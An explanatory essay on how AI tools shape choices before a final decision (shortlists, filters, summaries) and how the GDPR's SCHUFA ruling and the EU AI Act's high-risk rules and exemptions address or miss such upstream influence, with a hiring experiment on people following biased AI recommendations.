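# How AI shapes decisions before they are made, and why oversight looks mainly at the final decision

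## How a choice can be shaped before anyone decides

Most important decisions follow a series of smaller choices. People settle on a question, list possible answers and gather evidence about them, and then a person or committee picks one. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now used at every stage. They suggest hypotheses to scientists, rank candidate drugs for chemists, sort grants for officials and summarise studies for ministries. But AI law and public concern focus mostly on the last stage, where a system approves, refuses or ranks somebody.

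The final decision is the act that settles a matter, such as refusing a loan, approving a drug, awarding a grant or publishing a rule. Upstream influence is an effect on that decision from the questions asked, the options kept or the evidence produced beforehand.

Suppose a primary school has poor reading results and money for one new reading course. The head teacher puts the test scores through an AI analytics tool, which flags slow word recognition among the seven-year-olds, so the school asks which phonics course to buy. It might instead have asked why so many of the same children miss school on Mondays. The deputy head asks a chatbot for suitable courses and gets six names, out of perhaps forty on the market. Another AI tool summarizes the published evaluations of each course in one page. The governors read the six pages, argue for an hour and vote for the third course on the list.

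No software took part in the vote, and the governors were free to pick any of the six courses or none. But they never considered attendance, the other thirty-four courses, or whatever the summaries left out. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) uses the term "option-space" for the range of things that people come to regard as realistic or worth attempting. That range changed here, and the change may have served the children very well, since a busy deputy head without a chatbot might have found only two courses.

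A legal trigger is a condition that brings a use of AI under a rule, such as an AI output being the "principal basis" for a decision. Many legal triggers concern the final decision, which in this school involved no AI. Two terms from the US Food and Drug Administration fit the earlier stages better. Context of use is the specific role and scope of an AI model in answering a stated question, and model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence on that question. The chatbot's context of use was listing courses. Its model influence was high if nobody consulted another list, and much lower if the deputy head also rang three neighbouring schools.

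*Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the building of a language model of that name, measured how people and AI divided the work, using 769 task records from 56 participants. Participants reported that AI proposed and a person chose in 55.4% of decisions about methods, and that people made the final choice in 85.5% of those decisions. For goals and scope, AI supplied the proposal only 16.9% of the time. The researchers kept control of the question and the final choice, while AI did much of the work in between. The 85.5% figure does not show how much AI shaped the result, since a researcher would count as making the final choice whether they weighed five proposals or approved one with little scrutiny. The project's members warned that people might end up as reviewers who can only say "yes".

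### Errors of inclusion and errors of omission

A later check is a test or review that takes place after the AI produces its output and before that output affects people, such as a clinical trial, peer review or a period of public comment. Later checks vary a lot in strength, but even a perfect one works only on what reaches it. It may catch an error of inclusion, in which a filter passes on a bad option or false finding. It cannot catch an error of omission, in which the filter drops a good option or true finding, because the dropped item never reaches it.

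Suppose a company has 10,000 chemical compounds, and 100 of them would work against some disease, but nobody knows which. An AI model scores them all and keeps 200, of which 40 would work.

| | Would work | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the AI | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Discarded | 60 | 9,740 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The company tests the 200 in the laboratory, in animals and finally in patients. If the tests are good, they remove all 160 failures, which takes time and money. The company never tests the 60 working compounds among the 9,800, so no result shows that the model scored them too low.

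The company also can't tell how many working compounds it has lost. It found 40 in 200 tests, and it would have seen the same result whether the rejected compounds included no working ones or 600. To learn more, it would have to test compounds the model rejected, which is slow. With 60 working compounds among the 9,800 rejected, finding one would take about 163 tests on average, and a random sample of 200 would contain none about 29% of the time.

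Machine-learning researchers call this problem selective labels. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the examples of a bank, which observes repayment only on the loans it makes, and an employer, which observes job performance only in the people it hires. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a closely related problem has long been known in medicine as verification bias. If doctors order the definitive test only for selected patients, estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can be wrong.

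Real drug searches discard candidates on a much larger scale than the invented company does. In molecular docking, a program scores how well each molecule in a virtual library would fit a target protein, and chemists then make and test some of the best scorers. Docking need not involve AI, but it filters candidates in the same way. Researchers have typically focused on the top 0.01% or 0.001% of molecules, according to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (2026). *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) lists a screen of 490 million molecules from which chemists tested 506, about one in a million. It also describes false positives as a persistent problem with docking. These molecules are wrongly included because they score well, and laboratory tests then show that they are inactive.

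There is at least one rough estimate of the omissions. The review *G protein-coupled receptors* (2021) describes a screen of 138 million molecules against a dopamine receptor, in which researchers traced how the share of active compounds fell as the scores got worse. From that curve they predicted that about one molecule in 873 would bind with an affinity of one micromolar or better. That comes to some 158,000 molecules, and the chemists tested 541 compounds in all. Missing most of the rest does little harm, because a drug programme needs only a handful of good starting points. An omission matters more when the rejected item is a person, or a finding with no substitute.

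Omissions also come to light when rejected work gets a second chance. Scientists can send a rejected manuscript to another journal, so *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (2018) could examine which published papers had been rejected earlier. Papers in the top tenth of their journal for citations were 23.0% as likely as the others to have been desk-rejected (refused by an editor without outside review) and 41.1% as likely to have been rejected after review. Editors can evidently tell strong papers from ordinary ones to some degree, but they still turn away a fair number that go on to do well. These figures do not include abandoned manuscripts.

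Human filters have the same flaw as automated ones. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* (2026) describes a typical desk rejection as a quick decision by one editor, often based on the title and abstract, and reports only modest agreement when several editors of one journal screened the same submissions. This inconsistency gives papers some protection, because one editor may like a paper that another dislikes. That protection would weaken if every editor used the same filter. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found that people's everyday choices became less distinctive and less diverse when AI agents made them. Similarly, twenty journals that screened submissions with one model might well reject the same papers.

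### Keeping matters off the agenda

Political scientists were arguing about how decisions are shaped in advance long before AI had any part in it. In *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of power in the American city of New Haven, Robert Dahl roughly measured a person's influence by how often that person successfully initiated an important policy or vetoed someone else's. Bachrach and Baratz (1962) objected in *Two Faces of Power* that such a test finds only the power that shows up in decisions. They argued that people also exercise power by upholding values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues from coming up in public. When people do this most successfully, nobody can trace their part in it to a decision on any specific issue.

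*Two Faces of Power* reinterprets an example from Dahl's own material. A citizens' commission in New Haven did not initiate or veto the mayor's proposals, and Dahl concluded that it had virtually no power. The paper suggests that the facts fit equally well if the commission, or what it represented, was so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would oppose. The record of proposals and vetoes would look the same in both cases.

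Dahl had anticipated part of this. He granted in 1958 that an elite might shape opinion so thoroughly that the community seemed to agree with it, but he held that a researcher could confirm this only by examining concrete key decisions. His demand has some merit, because an issue that never came up leaves few traces and a critic can always allege one. But a researcher who examines only decisions cannot find such issues, which are what Bachrach and Baratz were looking for.

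It matters for AI whether this sort of power needs somebody who intends it. *Two Faces of Power* allows that people can be dominant without knowing it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged their position. A year later, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) defined the terms more narrowly. It used "nondecision-making" to mean confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. It reserved "power" for conflicts of interests or values in which one side complies because it fears a sanction, and used "influence" for cases where one person changes another's course of action without any threat. By that standard, the school's chatbot had at most influence over the governors, and whether they lost anything by it is a separate question.

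### The power of whoever writes the proposal

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much an agency gains in a local budget referendum when only it can make proposals. The agency, called the "agenda setter", proposes a level of spending, and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fall-back level set by law, called the status quo. The setter knows what the voters want and seeks the largest budget it can get.

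Suppose one voter stands for the majority, with an ideal budget of 50 and a status quo of 20. Also suppose the voter minds a budget that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. Because the status quo is 30 below the ideal, the voter will accept a budget up to 30 above the ideal, which is 80. (At 80 the voter is indifferent, which Romer and Rosenthal count as a yes.) A setter who would like 100 therefore proposes 80 and gets it. The voter chose freely and with full information, but ended up no better off than with 20. If rivals could also have made proposals, competition would have brought the budget to 50.

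More generally, for an ideal budget m and a status quo q below it, the largest budget that passes is

2m − q

so each unit off the status quo adds a unit to what the setter can extract. With a status quo of 40 the setter gets 60. With a status quo of zero the setter gets the full 100. Once the status quo reaches 50, no increase passes at all.

Romer and Rosenthal stress that, oddly, voters can therefore be better off if the agency may raise some tax without asking them. An agency free to spend 40 on its own authority can no longer threaten voters with 20. The same logic applies to their example of a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one, although in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the state of the old one. In 1978 they were still developing a possible test in Oregon, where the law tied a school district's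 fall-back budget to its spending in 1916. Their model predicted that, other things equal, districts with a small 1916 base would be spending more by then.

For a shortlist, the status quo is whatever happens if the decider rejects every option. Governors who must buy a course by Friday and have no time for another search will accept one that is far from the best.

Romer and Rosenthal assumed a single vote and a setter who knows the voters' preferences, and later work shows that the setter's power depends heavily on both assumptions. A proposer who is unsure what the other side will veto may do best to offer a menu of options, and in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) the person with the veto then frequently gets her first choice. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) shows, however, that a setter who makes proposals one after another, fitting each to the current default,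 can have dictatorial power under a condition that many collective choices meet.

All these voters can at least judge the proposal in front of them. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, study a responder who may be unable to. In their example every available policy has a number x, and the policy is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the responder. The numbers come at random from an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so a policy picked blindly gives each side 1 on average. But the proposer knows the numbers and, if the responder can never check, picks the policy with the highest x. The expected highest of K draws is

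1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

With three policies this is 1.83, and the responder still gains a little. With four it is 2.08, and she does better to refuse whatever the proposer offers. Accepting has become a bad bet only because of the selection, since the policies themselves are no worse than before.

However, distrust can lead a responder to reject proposals that would benefit both sides. With eight policies and a one-in-four chance that the responder can evaluate the proposal, Ali and colleagues calculate that the proposer offers something good for both sides in about 84% of cases, and that the responder approves only 34% of proposals. Asking for a menu helps if the menu is broad relative to the options available, but a narrow menu can make agreement even less likely, which is relevant when an AI tool offers three choices out of hundreds.

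### Influence without harm

This theory predicts harm only with a further assumption about what the proposer wants. If the setter shares the voter's ideal of 50, the setter proposes 50, and the voter gets the best possible budget without having to draft it. A ranking model has no preference for large budgets, but its developer or operator may have interests and can build them in. The model's omissions may equally come from sparse data or a badly chosen measure of success. In that case, the idea of a strategic proposer explains little, but the arithmetic of the 9,800 discarded compounds still applies in full.

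A good filter is also very useful. If the company had picked 200 of its 10,000 compounds at random, about two would have worked. With the AI model, it got 40 that worked. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real screens. The share of tested molecules that proved active rose as the docking scores improved, though the smaller of the two screens compared had only 34 tested molecules.

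A fair test compares the AI filter with whatever would otherwise have done the sorting. A company can do this without knowing how many good compounds exist. It runs both filters on the same 10,000 compounds and tests 200 picks from each. The filter that yields more successes has also left out fewer good compounds. This is harder with loan applicants or grant proposals, because someone has to fund some cases that the current filter would have rejected.

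## A credit score ruling and the EU AI Act

The leading European ruling on upstream influence arose from the case of a loan applicant, called OQ in the court papers. She applied for credit in Germany, and the lender turned her down after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that tells German businesses how creditworthy people are. SCHUFA calculates a score that estimates how likely a person is to behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan. It assumes that the person will behave as people with similar characteristics did.

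OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions about contracts. In 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, how to interpret the law. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice rejected the company's argument that only its partners made decisions.

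### Why the Court treated a score as a decision

The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The Court reads this as a ban that applies even if no one invokes it. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

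SCHUFA's defence fits the ordinary meaning of these words quite well, since the bank says yes or no, and a bank employee may have read the whole file first. But the Court asked whether the score itself met the conditions in Article 22. First, there had to be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but according to its preamble a decision "may include a measure", and the Court found the concept wide enough to include the result of a credit calculation. The decision also had to be solely automated. Once the score counted as the decision, this was easy to show, because SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, whatever a bank employee did afterwards.

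The bank's behaviour mattered only for the remaining condition, a significant effect on the person. The Wiesbaden judges had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low, and their question to the Court described a lender who "draws strongly" on the score. The Court concluded that a score with that much influence already affects the person significantly, so calculating it is itself an automated decision.

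The Court also gave a practical reason. If the score were only a "preparatory act" and the bank alone made the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain to OQ the logic behind her score. The bank might have to, but generally could not, because banks do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The Court called this a lacuna, or gap, in legal protection. This is the strongest part of the judgment because it should persuade even readers who find it odd to call a number a decision.

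The Court's reasoning is a little odd because it makes whether Article 22 covers a score depend on what a bank later does with it, which the scoring company may not know. SCHUFA can send the same score to one bank that refuses nearly every low scorer and to another that barely looks at it. On the Court's reasoning, SCHUFA has taken a decision about the person in the first case and perhaps not in the second, although it did the same thing in both.

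### How far the ruling reaches

The Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score. Suppose Bank A refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Bank B considers the score together with income and savings, and refuses 50 of every 100 low scorers, compared with 10 of every 100 otherwise similar applicants with good scores. Bank A's practice resembles the one in the case. Bank B refuses about 40 of every 100 low scorers because of their score, yet the score may not play the "determining role" that the Court described. The US test of whether an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision raises a similar difficulty.

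Article 22 also requires personal data and an identifiable person whom the decision affects. OQ's case had both. She also knew that the lender had refused her, which led her to ask questions. People screened out earlier in a process often don't know they have lost anything. Someone who never sees a job advertisement because software showed it to other people, for example, has no refusal to complain about.

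Part of the case went back to Wiesbaden, where the judges had to examine whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. They already had serious doubts, because German lawmakers, too, had regulated the later stage, the use of a score, and not its calculation.

In February 2025, the Court's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* added to that ruling. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how the assessment had used her data to reach its result. Telling the person how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but providing only a formula is not. A company that claims trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did with OQ, must give the material to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the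 person's.

Article 22 itself may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also have let companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft among the member states omitted the change to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported a day later that they were about to negotiate the final text. Both of the Commission's changes concern when an automated decision is lawful, not what counts as a decision,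 so the central point of the SCHUFA ruling would probably survive them.

### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The GDPR protects people whose personal data is processed. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies to AI systems in general, so it could have reached upstream uses that involve no personal data. But its main duties apply only to systems that count as "high-risk". Providers, the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market, must assess and reduce the risks, and make sure that the systems perform accurately and that people can oversee them. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, explains that rules are necessary because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system produced a given output. It may therefore be hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, for example in a hiring decision or an application for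 public benefits. Both examples involve a final decision about a particular person.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is that it is a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment. These products include medical devices but not medicines. The second is that the system's intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers only specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

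The European Commission published the most detailed reading of the list, its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, on 19 May 2026. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reported that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

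Companies have time to wait for it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original Annex III deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). EU lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

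Credit scoring is on the Annex III list, and the limits of the SCHUFA ruling matter less under the AI Act. The European Commission gives the example of a credit agency whose scoring system is high-risk even though the agency passes the scores to a third party, which makes the final decision on a loan or a tenancy. Nobody has to show how strongly the lender relied on the score, so the system would be high-risk at Bank B as well as at Bank A.

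The entry covers natural persons, so it leaves out systems that score only companies. It also leaves out systems that detect financial fraud, and the Commission would exclude these even where a lender may use their output to assess creditworthiness. If such a system wrongly flags an applicant, they could be refused a loan, as OQ was.

### Four exemptions and the exception for profiling

A system with a listed purpose can still fall outside the high-risk category if it meets any one of the four exemptions in Article 6(3). The examples below come from the European Commission.

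| Exemption | A system that qualifies | A system that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Labels documents "useful" or "less useful" for the person assessing them |
| Improving a completed human activity | Flags contradictions in finished work | Replaces a person's plan with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Looks for deviations in completed benefit checks | Infers criteria from earlier decisions and proposes a new assessment |
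| Preparatory task | Gives a benefits official references to the relevant law | Recommends an outcome in the official's case |

All four exemptions rest on the idea that the system does not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. The Act's preamble explains that such a system has no impact on the substance of the decision, and thereby on its outcome. The Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly because they exclude systems from rules that protect fundamental rights. However, once a system meets one of the four, nobody has to assess separately whether it is dangerous, and the Commission accepts that "certain risks might remain".

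The "preparatory task" exemption is much like SCHUFA's defence that it only supplied information for somebody else's decision. To judge whether a task is preparatory, the Commission looks at its role in the process and its "proximity to the final human decision". Role is a sensible test, but proximity is a doubtful one because an early filter can matter more than a late one. In the invented drug search, the model discarded most of the compounds long before anybody discussed the rest. The Commission does not rely on proximity alone, however. Scoring or ranking inputs is unlikely to qualify as a narrow procedural task, and evaluating a specific case cannot qualify as preparatory, however early it happens.

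None of the four exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. Credit scoring is a clear case, so SCHUFA could not use the preparatory exemption for it. Software that audits past hiring decisions for inconsistency may be exempt, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

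In the Commission's view, only a system's intended purpose determines whether it is on the list, so human involvement does not take it off. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from being listed. A provider may cite human involvement when arguing that a task really is procedural or preparatory, but cannot escape the rules "simply by adding" a human reviewer. Under Article 22, by contrast, adding a person can sometimes take a decision outside the ban because it is no longer solely automated.

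Before a system goes on the market, its provider makes the first decision about whether it is exempt. The provider must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the document, overrule the provider, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. But the provider has a financial interest in deciding that its tool doesn't influence decisions, because it can then sell the tool with fewer obligations.

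### Sorting CVs and scoring them

Recruitment shows how these tests work. Suppose a company receives 900 applications for one job and uses two AI tools to process them. One extracts degrees, employers and dates from the CVs and puts them in a database that recruiters can search. The other compares each CV with the job description and marks the "top 5 candidates". The European Commission would exempt the database tool and treat the ranking tool as high-risk, even though recruiters can override the ranking. The Commission's public overview is less precise and lists "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as high-risk.

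The distinction makes sense because the ranking tool judges applicants and the database tool doesn't, but the database tool can also hide applicants. If a recruiter searches for five years of project management experience, and the software has misread the dates on one CV or filed "led a team of twelve" under another heading, that applicant never appears in the results. The recruiter has no reason to suspect that anyone is missing. The Commission treats software that searches CVs by the recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist as high-risk, but a recruiter searching an exempt database can do much the same thing.

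The Commission partly addresses this by treating components as one system if they work together and their joint output materially influences a decision. A provider therefore cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts that look harmless. This should cover a database tool with its own shortlisting function, but it does less to cover a plain database that recruiters search by hand.

In other respects the guidelines cover AI used well before a hiring decision. Targeted job advertising is on the Annex III list because it affects who learns of a vacancy. A tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, but one that comes up with the required qualifications itself is high-risk. The Commission explains that a job description may strongly influence who succeeds, and that drafting it from past recruitment patterns can build in discrimination.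 Here it treats AI that sets the criteria for a choice much like AI that applies them. Within employment, then, the Act covers more than the final decision.

The classification also depends on who uses the tool. Software that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is high-risk if an employment agency runs it, because the ranking affects which jobs the agency shows people. If the jobseeker runs similar software, it is not on the high-risk list. The Commission's reason is that the candidate, not the employer, controls the tool. That is fair with regard to responsibility, but a good vacancy near the bottom of the ranking is equally hard to find in both cases.

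### Summaries for officials and judges

Summaries are harder to classify than scores, because a summary can change a decision without recommending anything. The European Commission would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for an official who grants or refuses healthcare benefits. The system only condenses the reports, and the official must review their relevant information before deciding. The Commission would also exempt a system that summarises a conversation between an official and an applicant, if the official was present and can check the summary.

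The two cases differ in how easily an official can notice an omission. An official who sat through the conversation may well notice if the summary leaves out the applicant's second illness. An official with 80 pages of medical reports would have to read them to notice, and the summary is meant to save that reading. The exemption therefore assumes a careful reader. The wording of the law cannot establish whether people in fact correct what AI gives them, which has to be tested in experiments.

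Other examples suggest that the Commission sees the problem. A chatbot that tells a benefits official an applicant's age is exempt, but one that answers legal questions tailored to the applicant's case is high-risk. In the courts, transcribing a hearing is not on the list of high-risk uses, but that could change if AI then selects the key arguments for the judge. A good summary of a medical report also selects the key points, and it is not obvious why doing this for a judge should be more suspect than doing it for a benefits official, unless judges' work deserves more protection.

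A fraud flag is a clearer case of upstream influence. In the Commission's example, a system marks some benefit applications as suspicious, and an official then investigates each one. Only the official decides whether there was fraud, but the system is still high-risk because a flag can lead to benefits being delayed, suspended or refused. The investigation can clear wrongly flagged applicants, but it does not catch fraudulent applications that the system missed, which cost the public money rather than harming an applicant.

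### Uses that are not on the list

These distinctions matter only for uses listed in Annex III. A lawyer first asks whether the Act covers the system, then whether its intended purpose appears in Annex III, and only then whether an exemption applies. For a system that ranks chemical compounds, the analysis ends before anyone asks whether ranking is "preparatory". The system might materially influence every later step in a drug programme and still not be high-risk.

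The list also leaves out much upstream influence on people. The European Commission would generally not count a system for evaluating tender offers as high-risk, as long as the system judges the offers and does not in effect select or exclude self-employed people. A chatbot chose among suppliers in a similar way to produce the primary school's list of six reading courses. Systems meant to influence elections or voting are on the list, but a general recommender system that shapes political opinions is not, because its provider did not intend that effect. Bachrach and Baratz thought people could hold power over an agenda without knowing it, and a test based on intended purpose is poorly suited to that kind of influence.

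The intended-purpose test has the advantage that a provider can know its duties before it sells anything. The European Commission has also tried to stop providers from abusing the test. If a company advertises an AI system for every sort of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will assume that the intended purpose includes them. Excluding them in the terms of service will not help if the marketing contradicts the exclusion. But this only brings in general systems for uses on the Act's high-risk list, which does not include advising on chemistry or policy.

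The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, and it must review the list every year. But Article 7 requires a new use to fall within one of the eight existing areas and carry at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Evidence for ministers might conceivably fit under "democratic processes". Drug discovery does not obviously fit anywhere, so adding it would probably require the Parliament and the member states to amend the Act.

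### The exclusions for scientific research

The Act also has exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, "including their output", if they were developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on AI systems before they are placed on the market or put into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

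According to the Act's preamble, both exemptions exist because the law should respect the freedom of science and should not undermine research and development. They also make practical sense, because a laboratory may try fifty versions of a model in a month and discard forty-nine, and it would be unreasonable to demand full documentation for each. Article 2(8) is further justified because an unfinished system normally affects nobody outside the laboratory. If a company later sells the system for a listed use, the ordinary duties apply.

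Article 2(6) is harder to defend on that ground, because the systems it covers are in use and their output leaves the laboratory. Chemists later test compounds, and other researchers try to repeat surprising results, but these checks will not catch an error of omission, such as a good hypothesis that a model ranks 400th when the laboratory can test only ten. The exclusion has a sound reason, but it leaves scientists to decide whether and how to check for such omissions.

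Three uses show how the rules combine.

| Use of AI | Article 22 of the GDPR | Annex III of the AI Act | Research exclusion in Article 2(6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking compounds for a drug company | No: the data describe molecules | Not listed | Yes, if the tool exists only for research and development |
| Proposing hypotheses to scientists | No: the output decides nothing about a particular person | Not listed | Yes for a specialised research tool, no for a general chatbot |
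| Summarising evidence for a minister | No: a general policy is not a decision about one person | Not listed | No: the purpose is government |

The research exclusion makes little difference to the ranking of compounds. Even if a drug company lost the argument about Article 2(6), perhaps because it also uses the software to plan production, the ranking would still not be high-risk, because drug discovery is not on the list. Extending the high-risk rules to drug discovery would therefore mean changing both the list and the exclusion. It would also be hard to say whose rights the new rules protected. OQ could point to her own score and loan, but nobody can know which patients would have benefited from a discarded compound.

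Whether Article 2(6) exempts an AI system that suggests hypotheses depends on which tool the scientist uses. According to the preamble, a system used for research stays under the Act unless it was developed solely for research. Two biologists could therefore get the same suggestion, one from a specialised program outside the Act and the other from a general chatbot covered by it. The company behind the chatbot's underlying model has duties under a separate chapter on general-purpose models, but those duties concern the model as a whole, and nobody has to check whether it keeps steering biologists towards the same few genes.

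Suppose a ministry asks an AI system to summarise 300 studies on a disability benefit, and the minister reads the four-page summary and tightens the conditions for everyone who claims the benefit. The research exclusion does not cover this use, but the system is not high-risk anyway, because it does not evaluate anyone's eligibility. If an official later uses the same software to summarise one claimant's medical reports, that use falls within Annex III, and the provider has to show that an exemption applies, record its reasons and register the system.

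## An experiment with people who choose from AI recommendations

Rules that focus on the final decision rely on the person who makes it. If that person notices bad AI advice and overrules it, earlier errors do limited damage. In hiring, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

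In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how well people correct a racially biased AI when they choose from its recommendations. They recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the choices of 528 of them. Each participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to pick three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth man was plainly unqualified, and the AI never recommended him. Names and student societies on the CVs signalled each man's race.

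The experiment used 16 jobs. Half, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, paid $110,000 to $135,000 a year, and half, such as housekeeper and usher, paid $30,000 to $35,000.

The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its bias. Everyone did one round without recommendations, then three rounds with recommendations, and the order of those three was random. In the neutral round, the AI recommended one white and one non-white candidate. In the severely biased round, it recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. To set the moderate level of bias, the researchers had three real language models rank CVs against job descriptions and measured how often white candidates ranked highest. The simulated AI then favoured white candidates at the same rates, or non-white candidates in a reversed version.

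The table shows how often the AI favoured white candidates and how often participants picked two white candidates and one non-white candidate instead of the reverse. The figures for participants are estimates from a statistical model.

| AI recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: participants | Low-paid jobs: AI | Low-paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
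| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias for non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. When it was severely biased, their choices were a little less biased than its recommendations but still shifted most of the way toward them. Wilson and colleagues compared each biased condition with the rounds that had no AI or a neutral one, and 13 of the 16 differences were statistically significant.

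The 90% figure can make the gap between candidates seem larger than it was. Participants had three interviews to give and the severely biased AI recommended only two people, so even someone who followed it completely also interviewed a candidate it had not recommended. When the AI recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs, each white candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and each non-white candidate about 55%. Without AI, everyone's chance was about 75%. The gap is still large, given that the candidates were equally good.

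Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, conclude that rules requiring a "human in the loop" fall short, because AI can change people's decisions without their knowledge. The result supports their main point, since the participants did not remove the bias. It is less clear that the participants lost their autonomy. They had four minutes to choose among four equally good candidates, and using the AI's suggestion to break a tie is fairly sensible. The experiment does not show that they would have picked a worse candidate because the AI recommended him.

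The bias was also hard for reviewers to detect. An unbiased AI picking two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick two of the same race one time in three, so a reviewer can't tell bias from chance by looking at one such shortlist. The bias would be easy to see across a thousand shortlists, but recruiters usually look at applicants for one job at a time.

### When people resist bad advice

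Before choosing candidates, some participants took an implicit association test, a sorting task that uses reaction times to measure how closely people associate race with social status. According to the university's announcement, bias fell by 13% among people who took the test first. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result. The order of the tasks changed how people treated well-paid and low-paid jobs overall, but none of the follow-up comparisons between specific groups was statistically significant. People's scores on the test also didn't predict whom they chose.

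What participants thought of the AI made more difference, but the effect depended on the direction of the AI's bias. Some participants said afterwards that its recommendations had not been important to them. When the AI was severely biased in line with a common stereotype, recommending white men for well-paid jobs and non-white men for low-paid ones, these participants' choices moved by only 4 percentage points on average from their choices without AI. When an equally severe bias ran against the stereotype, their choices moved by 49 points. They seem to have resisted the bias only when they recognised it. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the result fits other evidence.

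Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) ran a similar experiment in which 260 people chose between German and Turkish candidates. As Wilson and colleagues report, people relied less on the AI's recommendations when they noticed the bias. Other studies disagree about whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias, probably in good part because some errors are easier to see than others. A reviewer can easily reject a recommendation to hire a plumber as a nurse, but if the AI slightly favors one group across hundreds of shortlists, she sees nothing to object to.

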